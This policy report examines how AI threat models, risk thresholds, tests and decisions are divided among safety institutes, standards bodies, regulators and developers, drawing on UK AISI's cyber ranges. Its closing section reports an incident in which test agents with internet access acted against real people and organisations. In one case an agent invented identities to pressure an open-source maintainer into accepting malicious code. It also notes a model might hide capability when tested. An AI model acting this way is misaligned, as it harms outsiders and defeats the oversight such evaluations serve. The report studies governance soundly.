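# Dividing the Work Between AI Evaluators and Standard Setters

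## The work to be divided and the bodies that do it

Several governments now check advanced AI systems for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Evaluation bodies build and run tests and report the results. Standard-setting bodies write the requirements, definitions and test methods that others apply, which may or may not be legally binding. Both depend on someone first defining the harm, describing how an AI system might contribute to it, and deciding how much risk is tolerable. Countries divide these jobs differently, and some of the jobs are not assigned to anyone.

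The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network named Zero Energy. It was meant to be AISI's hardest hacking test, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had completed it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker can reuse) of an administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI gave them that goal but no hints, and had not planted a route to it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6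 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result came with caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But many British companies have weak security, and he thought the newest models might well break into some of their networks without human help. He told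 organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

No public body had said in advance which result would be too dangerous, or what would follow if a model reached it. Several developers, including OpenAI, have their own thresholds, but AISI had no public one to apply. The responses are consistent with that lack of a threshold. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates a weakly defended network. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* closes with advice to install security updates and control access. Eight months later two models beat a much harder range in every completed run, and organisations got advice on largely the same basics. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh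 acknowledged that only the urgency was new.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Turning a worry about AI into action takes seven pieces of work, each of which produces something the next one needs.

| Link | What it produces | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and what an AI system would add | Knowledge of the harm itself: how attackers work, how pathogens spread, what hostile groups want |
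| Threshold | A level of capability or risk at which some action should follow | Risk analysis, plus the standing to say how much risk the public should bear |
| Test method | Tasks, conditions and scoring rules that others can repeat | Experimental design, software engineering, help from domain experts |
| Measurement | Scores for a particular model | Access to the model, and enough craft to draw out its best performance |
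| Finding | A statement of what the scores do and do not support | Statistics, and judgement about the test's limits |
| Decision | Release, delay, restriction, a warning, or nothing | Legal authority or ownership of the model, and a view of the benefits as well as the risks |
| Follow-up | Evidence that the decision took effect and still fits | Inspection, incident reporting, enforcement |

The early links are easy to underrate because they produce only documents. An early AISI project shows how a test can drift from its threat model. Before the first AI safety summit in November 2023, AISI and the security company Trail of Bits wanted to know how much language models help a novice carry out a cyberattack. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), Trail of Bits broke an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, then scored the models' performance against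 that of experts. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could show which tasks a model did well, but experts still had to judge how much the model would help a novice. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take its result to show.

Thresholds also need to be described carefully. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates the criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable from those for measuring it and those for choosing between options such as releasing a model or holding it back. Frontier developers mostly use a capability level instead of criteria for acceptable risk. This makes safety measures harder to justify and calibrate, because a capability level isn't directly tied to a concrete accident or harm.

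Even a capability threshold can leave a key term undefined. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, and one way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone. The Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet this threshold, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. But Irregular, a private evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones, as reported in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Both results can be correct if the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Someone has to define the term, because more test runs would not settle the matter. That should probably be someone who knows how real networks are defended and has no stake in the answer.

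Reporting findings is also a separate task from making decisions. AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented the report as data for decision makers, with no policy recommendations intended. It is reasonable for a testing body to stop there, provided that somebody else acts on the data. AISI has been open about the limits of its data. In May 2026, after models had advanced faster than it projected, it said that its evidence could not show when AI would reach specific capability thresholds, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

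### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Older industries have names for most of these steps, which are useful because AI policy often fails to distinguish the roles. Conformity assessment is the general term for checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The reference vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together write most worldwide technical standards.

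A requirement, in this vocabulary, is a need or expectation that someone has stated, for example in a law or a technical standard. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is adequate, and a decision follows on whether it shows that the object meets the requirement. Attestation means issuing a statement that it does. The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Surveillance repeats some of the checks later to keep the statement valid. Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester or certifier is itself competent and impartial.

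People most often confuse testing with attestation. A laboratory can report accurate data without vouching for anything. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that testing does not include attestation. AISI tests in this sense. In its 2024 account of its methods, it disclaims any aim of designating a system "safe" and any responsibility for a developer's release decision. A company whose model AISI has evaluated has therefore received no certificate, and AISI could hardly issue one without a requirement to certify against.

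A certificate can also mislead if the requirement behind it is too narrow. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested for electrical safety against a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. The pot can pass every test and still be dangerous. The equivalent in AI would be a standard for refusing harmful requests that didn't cover whether users can get round the refusals.

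ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who does them:

- First-party assessment is the work of whoever provides the object. It stays first-party if the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work.
- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a buyer. ISO/IEC put regulators that protect consumers and the public in this group.
- Third-party assessment comes from someone independent of the provider who has no user's interest either.

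In AI policy, "third party" tends to mean anyone outside the company. Under the stricter definition, a contractor that tests a model on a developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. A government institute that tests models to protect the public is harder to classify, but is arguably a second party. Who controls the tester and what the tester gains from a given result matter more than the label.

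When a scheme has all of these parts, a regulator can leave the testing to others. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires products used in workplaces to meet safety requirements. Private laboratories assess the products, and the agency recognises and audits the laboratories. The Federal Communications Commission lets approved private bodies certify radio devices, and requires them to sample devices afterwards and report their findings each year. Both agencies can do this without a large laboratory of their own, provided their requirements are clear enough for others to test against.

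AI systems get plenty of testing, but there is much less work on setting standards for it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that regulators explain why companies must evaluate their systems but mostly don't specify how. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which implies repeatable evaluation, but leaves the technical detail to industry practice. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI evidence likewise ties credibility to the context of use and sets no fixed performance level.

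### The kinds of body

Few organisations have all the skills this work requires. AI safety institutes are government technical bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without regulatory powers. National measurement institutes are older and cover more fields. The American one, NIST, develops measurement methods and guidance for many industries but does not regulate. Its AI Risk Management Framework treats testing and evaluation as a core activity in the life of an AI system. NIST also houses the US government's AI testing centre, which was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in June 2025, then CAISSI in autumn 2026.

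Formal standards organisations write documents by consensus, through committees of national members. An ISO committee drafted the ISO/IEC vocabulary, for example. CEN, which works at the European level alongside its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, approved it as a European standard in May 2020. National members in 34 countries, including Britain, then had until December to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia's standards institute published its version that September. This process is good at getting many countries to use the same words. It does not include running tests, and the resulting standards are voluntary unless a law gives them force, as EU law can for a harmonised standard.

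Regulators, unlike standards bodies, can compel a company to act. Security agencies such as the NCSC know how real attackers behave, and much of that knowledge is secret. One of the government's main arguments for a state tester, made in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was that only governments can run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The paper also pointed out that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results.

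Private evaluators include non-profit groups such as METR, which measures how well AI systems work autonomously, and companies such as Irregular and Trail of Bits. These evaluators entered the field early and supply skills that public bodies lack. By February 2024, AISI had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Some governments are considering licences for private evaluators.

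Research groups and expert panels do much of the conceptual work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, develops ideas for common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research, because companies have set their own ad hoc and with limited justification. Countries at the 2023 summit agreed to a more official effort, an international "State of the Science" report. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair its writers, with advisers from the participating countries, and AISI housed the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research on the risks without making policy or regulatory recommendations, so the people best placed to describe the risks had no mandate to say how much risk to accept.

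### The first AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are the newest of these kinds of body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces them to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. (The institute took its present name in February 2025.) The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff.

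Araujo and colleagues treat these three as a first wave with common features. They were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, and their mandate was the safety of advanced AI rather than general AI policy. Their functions were research, standards and international cooperation, and evaluations were part of all three. Research produced new tests, the tests could inform standards, and governments could cooperate by sharing results. The emphasis differed in practice. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan's planned to draw on tests from abroad and had ruled out doing its own research and development.

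Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the institutes' lack of formal power. It kept them small and quick, spared them the procedures that come with coercive authority, and kept them out of some of the political fights over AI. It also left them dependent on goodwill. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 it published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but conceded that a country relying on others'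 technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent. An institute without formal powers can therefore lose the access it needs to measure models and produce findings.

Critics quoted by Araujo and colleagues also worried that the institutes neglected matters such as bias, that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and that closeness to industry might compromise their impartiality. Even so, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up similar institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. It warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if each country develops its own standards.

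The EU AI Office, which dates from early 2024, has a unit for AI safety and evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute would, but it also regulates. Most of the bodies described here likewise do several parts of the work. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that experts at an Oxford workshop saw the institutes as evaluators, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers. The American institute was preparing to test models when it wrote its first draft guidance on misuse, which covered threat profiles and ways to define risk thresholds. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy and later turned the result into advice.

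The division of labour is therefore primarily between functions rather than organisations, and an organisation chart can hide it. AISI, nominally a tester, also decides which dangers to look for. It says that independence protects this choice, among other things, because an outside evaluator has no commercial reason to avoid an awkward risk. But according to its 2024 account, the risks on its first agenda had to be significant and plausible, and AISI had to be able to test for them, in-house or through a partner. The second condition is sensible for a new institute with two dozen researchers, but it also means that a serious danger could drop off the list because nobody had yet built a test for it. A separate body responsible for threat models would have had less reason to leave it out.

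## Defining the risk and setting the threshold

Once a threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. That threshold combines an estimate with a judgement. The estimate covers how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much a given system adds to the risk, and experts can improve it with evidence. The judgement is how much of that risk people should accept in return for the system's benefits. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a hundred people. Some would release it, because an average of one death every ten years looks small beside, say, faster drug research. Others would refuse to run that risk for any commercial product, and more testing would not settle the disagreement because both groups already accept the same estimate.

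*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how, in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the analysis with them. One reason to set the criteria first is that people who have already seen the result, and want the product released, will be tempted to loosen them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still has one. It is implicit in the safeguards the developer chooses, so outsiders can hardly examine it or notice if it becomes laxer.

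*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes thresholds by what they measure, which can be compute, capability or risk. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is easy to count but only loosely related to harm. The EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, measures what people care about, but estimates for rare catastrophes can span a huge range. Capability thresholds, which frontier developers usually choose, fall between the two in both ease of measurement and closeness to harm.

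### The Seoul promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish how it measures and manages severe risks, and to say at what point such a risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards. The text quoted by Raman and colleagues let each company choose where to set its thresholds and whether to base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them.

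At the same summit, twenty-seven countries and the EU also announced that they intended to define thresholds for frontier systems before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They seem to have made very little progress. In a consultation report a month before Paris, The Future Society, a non-profit, was still asking the participants and the AI safety institutes for concrete thresholds. Raman and colleagues wrote in February that intolerable risk had no common definition or scale. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had to build its common thresholds from companies' documents, and found no existing instrument that could enforce a shared minimum. The United States now has a government threshold, but it is classified.

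The companies did better, at least in what they published. Twelve had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the grades cover what companies wrote rather than what they do. But the Seoul commitment was to write down what would be intolerable, so the low scores on risk tolerance matter.

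### Catastrophe in law

Legislators in California and New York have come closest to setting a public numerical threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, both laws define a risk as catastrophic if it would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California law counts only harm from a single incident.

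These definitions specify how severe an outcome must be, but not how likely it must be before a developer has to hold a model back. The legislature has left companies to decide what probability is tolerable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, refers to "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. OpenAI's paraphrase of the statute also mentions only fatalities, although the statute counts serious injuries too.

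The penalties also depend on each developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of that framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. There is no common standard that a developer could be fined for missing, so developers have an incentive to limit their risk of fines by promising less.

### Three developers' cyber thresholds

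The differences between developers are easiest to see in cyber risk. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Developer and level | What a model must do to reach it | Type | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Capability | None stated |
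| OpenAI, Critical | Build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Capability | None stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – |

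The newest versions change little. The April 2026 edition of Google's framework added a lower tier for significant but not severe risks in biology and a few other areas, but not in cyber, where the wording is unchanged from the 2025 edition. OpenAI's governance framework has three cyber tiers. The upper two largely reuse the High and Critical wording, though the middle tier adds that the help must go to "small organizations". Anthropic postponed a decision on cyber in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, although it still runs cyber evaluations.

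If a model can take over a moderately well-defended company network by itself, test results alone can show that it meets OpenAI's High threshold. To tell whether it meets Google's, an evaluator would also need to know how many attackers would use the model, how well they would have done without generative AI, how much damage the extra attacks would cause, and how much damage counts as "severe scale". If access to the model is narrow, or most of its users could already mount such attacks, the added harm might be modest. The model could then meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google's, even if both companies applied their rules honestly. An evaluator therefore can't say whether a model crossed "the" cyber threshold without knowing which company's threshold is meant.

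Something close to this happened in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's two ranges, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and launched a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same range, completing it in 3 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High but crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, because that policy had none for cyber.

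OpenAI's upper level has no counterpart in the other two policies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that on 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra was its first model to cross the threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release, with limits on access to the cyber capabilities. In November it gave another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. "Critical" therefore calls for stronger safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI wrote the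 definition, judged the model against it and decided which safeguards were sufficient.

The definitions may soon change again. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, partly because training and testing such models internally had become riskier.

### Expected harm for one kind of attack

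*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to put these policies on one scale by converting capabilities into expected harm, the average amount of harm per year. For each type of attack:

Expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

Added harm = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it

The paper then multiplies the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. One of its ten types of attack is ransomware and network takeover at large companies. **All the inputs below are illustrative.** The researchers set the ten baselines to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime.

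1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attacks a year. Half succeed, at $4 million each, so the baseline is $100 billion.
2. A model like Mythos Preview adds 10% to the number of attacks, or 5,000. These succeed 60% of the time, a rate taken from the model's 6 completions in 10 on The Last Ones. They cause $12 billion of harm.
3. The total with AI is $112 billion. Subtracting the baseline leaves $12 billion of added harm if anyone can use the model through a public API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to it.

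| Release condition | Illustrative multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download and modify the model) | 2.0 | $24 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $12 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| Use inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 |

The table shows why a capability level alone can't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. It also identifies what an auditor would have to check. The figure for vetted customers assumes that identity checks, monitoring and account security keep out more than 99% of this danger, and the researchers had no measurements to support that. Across all ten types of attack, the added harm from a public API comes to $67.9 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring that below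 $1 billion, the figure in the California law. (The comparison is loose, since the law counts a single incident and the calculation adds up a whole year.)

An obvious objection is that these figures are falsely precise. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the harm figures in the example scale with it. The success rate is even less certain. The paper elsewhere multiplies the success rates for each stage of a similar attack, such as getting in, gaining privileges and moving through the network, and gets 8.4% instead of 60%. At that rate, the added harm in the example would fall from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The example also assumes that the original 50,000 attacks don't become more effective. If they also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion.

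The researchers acknowledge most of this, but reply that their main conclusion needs only a rough answer, because the estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even at the bottom of the $500 billion estimate's range. They had also left out the benefits of AI to defenders, so they tested a case in which defensive AI cancelled out all the added harm from phishing, simple malware and other low-skill crime, and found that about $18 billion would remain. Unlike the phrase "severe scale", an explicit calculation also lets critics replace one number at a time.

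But the calculation is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold. About 73% of the total comes from low-skill crime, where the paper assumes large effects from AI regardless of how the model performs on the range. On these assumptions, a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add about $49.9 billion a year. Earlier models would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit along with Mythos Preview, so the limit would not distinguish between them. The paper instead proposes a minimum threshold of any full completion of the range under fixed test conditions, because no model before 2026 had managed one. This is a sensible point at which to start paying attention, but the researchers accept that it does not depend on the dollar figures.

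### Why biology has no number yet

The same paper reports a failed attempt to derive a threshold for biological weapons. For cybercrime, researchers can check their estimates against breach reports, insurance claims and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per attack are all hypothetical. Experts can give careful estimates, but there are too few past attacks to test them against.

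The available tests do not fill the gap. The paper divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Models now score near the maximum on questions about planning, which mostly requires information. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and better planning may add little to the overall risk while those stages remain hard. This may change, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools are starting to lower the practical barriers. No available test combines coverage of all six stages, room for models to improve and validation across companies.

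Trials that measure how much a model helps people come closest, but their results are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores to 1.82 times the comparison level and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later drop could be noise. A model might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

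According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the researchers still need expert estimates for each stage, made by a method that all the companies accept. With these estimates, the researchers would set the threshold at a pre-registered increase in the chance of a successful attack, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

The companies agree more closely on wording here than on cyber. At the lower level, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe a model that helps people with limited expertise or resources. But the thresholds are still hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold, and that on a literal reading of the upper one, "many models already" gave significant help. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this uncertainty by treating some models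 as over the lower threshold as a precaution. This is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about tolerable risk, because it determines who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

The researchers' biological threshold also doesn't match the law. They aimed it at mass-casualty attacks because companies wrote their policies with those in mind. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53, but it would be far smaller than the attacks the threshold is aimed at.

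### Proxies and moving baselines

Critics of capability thresholds say that capability is a poor proxy for risk. The ransomware example supports them, since the same model adds $24 billion of harm under one form of release and almost nothing under another. Raman and colleagues also call capability an imperfect proxy, and worry that a focus on dramatic misuse leaves out slower harms such as large-scale discrimination. The main reply is that evaluators can measure a capability before release, whereas harm only shows up afterwards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise in 2024, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adopts. Risk estimates help to set the capability threshold, and the capability then acts as the trigger. This works only if somebody redoes the risk estimate as attackers and defences change.

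A different problem arises when the point of comparison changes. Google measures added harm against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers which other models are publicly available. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another one just as easily. But it's dangerous as a rule for a whole industry, because ten companies could each add a little risk to what the others had already released, and none would be responsible for the total. Stelling and colleagues found several developers measuring risk against competitors and warned that standards could weaken collectively.

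A fixed date avoids this. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, and it may eventually be a poor guide to what withholding a particular model would achieve. It seems best to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to let a decision-maker consider rivals' models openly and separately.

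### Who may set the tolerable risk

Developers have set most of the public thresholds so far, and they deserve some credit for it. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels it described. Developers know their systems best and can revise a definition within weeks. But they also profit from release, while the victims of a ransomware attack had no say in where the threshold was set. Google's framework leaves the decision on acceptable risk to an internal governance function, which is supposed to balance safety with innovation. Competition makes the conflict worse. Google acknowledges that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, which no single company can arrange.

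Outsiders who lack a mandate can't do much better, because a common minimum built from companies' own policies will tend towards the most permissive one. The attempt to harmonise thresholds for automated AI research is an example. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year, with the increase plausibly due to AI. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of normal progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* chose the fivefold version as the one that all the main companies had implicitly accepted. Mythos Preview, at about 2.7 times the earlier trend, did not cross that threshold. It would have crossed Anthropic's if that pace had lasted a year and AI had caused it.

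The case for legislatures is that they can legitimately impose a risk on people who didn't agree to it, and voters can remove their members. However, they are slow, and few members could interpret a 6-in-10 result on a cyber range. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers start from the outcome they want and make it possible to replace both the metric and the number when technology changes. The report is discussing thresholds for duties such as disclosure and outside assessment, but the advice applies equally well to tolerable risk. A law can state the harm and its tolerable probability, which should go out of date slowly, and leave the capability level to someone who can update it.

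A regulator is the natural candidate for that second job because it can demand evidence and act when a company fails to meet the standard. The EU has given a regulator part of this role. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The companies still draft the thresholds, but the office can question them. A regulator without its own technical staff would need advice from an AI safety institute, because it would otherwise depend on the companies for most of what it knew. An institute can judge which test results correspond to which real attacks better than almost anyone else in government, but it would be a poor choice to set the tolerable level. Most institutes have no legal mandate to decide for the public, and one that relies on voluntary access would be setting limits for the same companies that grant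 it access.

Standards organisations could settle narrower questions, such as what makes a network "reasonably hardened" or how much computing power a model should get during a test. Such standards would have removed some of the confusion over Astra. But committee consensus is a much weaker basis for deciding how many deaths the public should risk.

Raman and colleagues prefer deliberation among many groups, with wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Consultation would probably improve the thresholds, especially if it included people likely to bear the harm. Somebody still has to adopt them and answer for them, and an elected body should do so for the tolerable probability of a catastrophe. California and New York have defined the harm, but neither definition includes a probability.

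## Building tests that can show whether a threshold is crossed

Before testing a model against a threshold that refers to a "hardened target", an evaluator has to pick a network, a starting point, a budget and a definition of success. Many of these choices are technical, and test builders should make them. Others change what the threshold means, but test builders often make those too because whoever wrote the threshold left them open. AISI has had to make many choices of both kinds for its cyber ranges, the simulated networks it gives models to attack.

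### Choosing the tasks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, small puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are easy to repeat, but each covers only one or two skills. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step test that it thought would take a human about 20 hours. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

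Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models beat in every completed run, is closer to a well-run company's network. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security, it has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The network is still unusual because everything runs on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities, and because it has no real users to trick and no forgotten old servers. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. Anyone comparing the result with OpenAI's threshold has to decide whether a network without those protections still counts as hardened.

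A range can also test a different skill from the one it is meant to test. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed at first, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems.

The most important choice at this stage is whose attack the task represents. Zero Energy tests a model working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the same model would help a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned to study that question. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges in the trial, which was designed to show how much access to AI helps attackers below expert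 level. A government worried about unskilled criminals needs a trial like this, while one worried about autonomous attacks needs a cyber range. A testing body can advise on which to build first, but the choice should depend on the threat model.

### Setting up the environment

AISI develops Inspect, open-source software for building and running evaluations. An Inspect evaluation combines a set of tasks, a "solver" (the procedure or agent through which the model works on them) and a scorer. In June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of the research software around Inspect. Shared software makes it much easier for another laboratory to repeat a test, but whoever sets up the test still decides what the model may access, how long it may work and what counts as a solution.

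Whether to allow internet access is one of the harder decisions in designing a test. Real attackers have it, so AISI used to allow it in cyber tests, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in July 2026, when it tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

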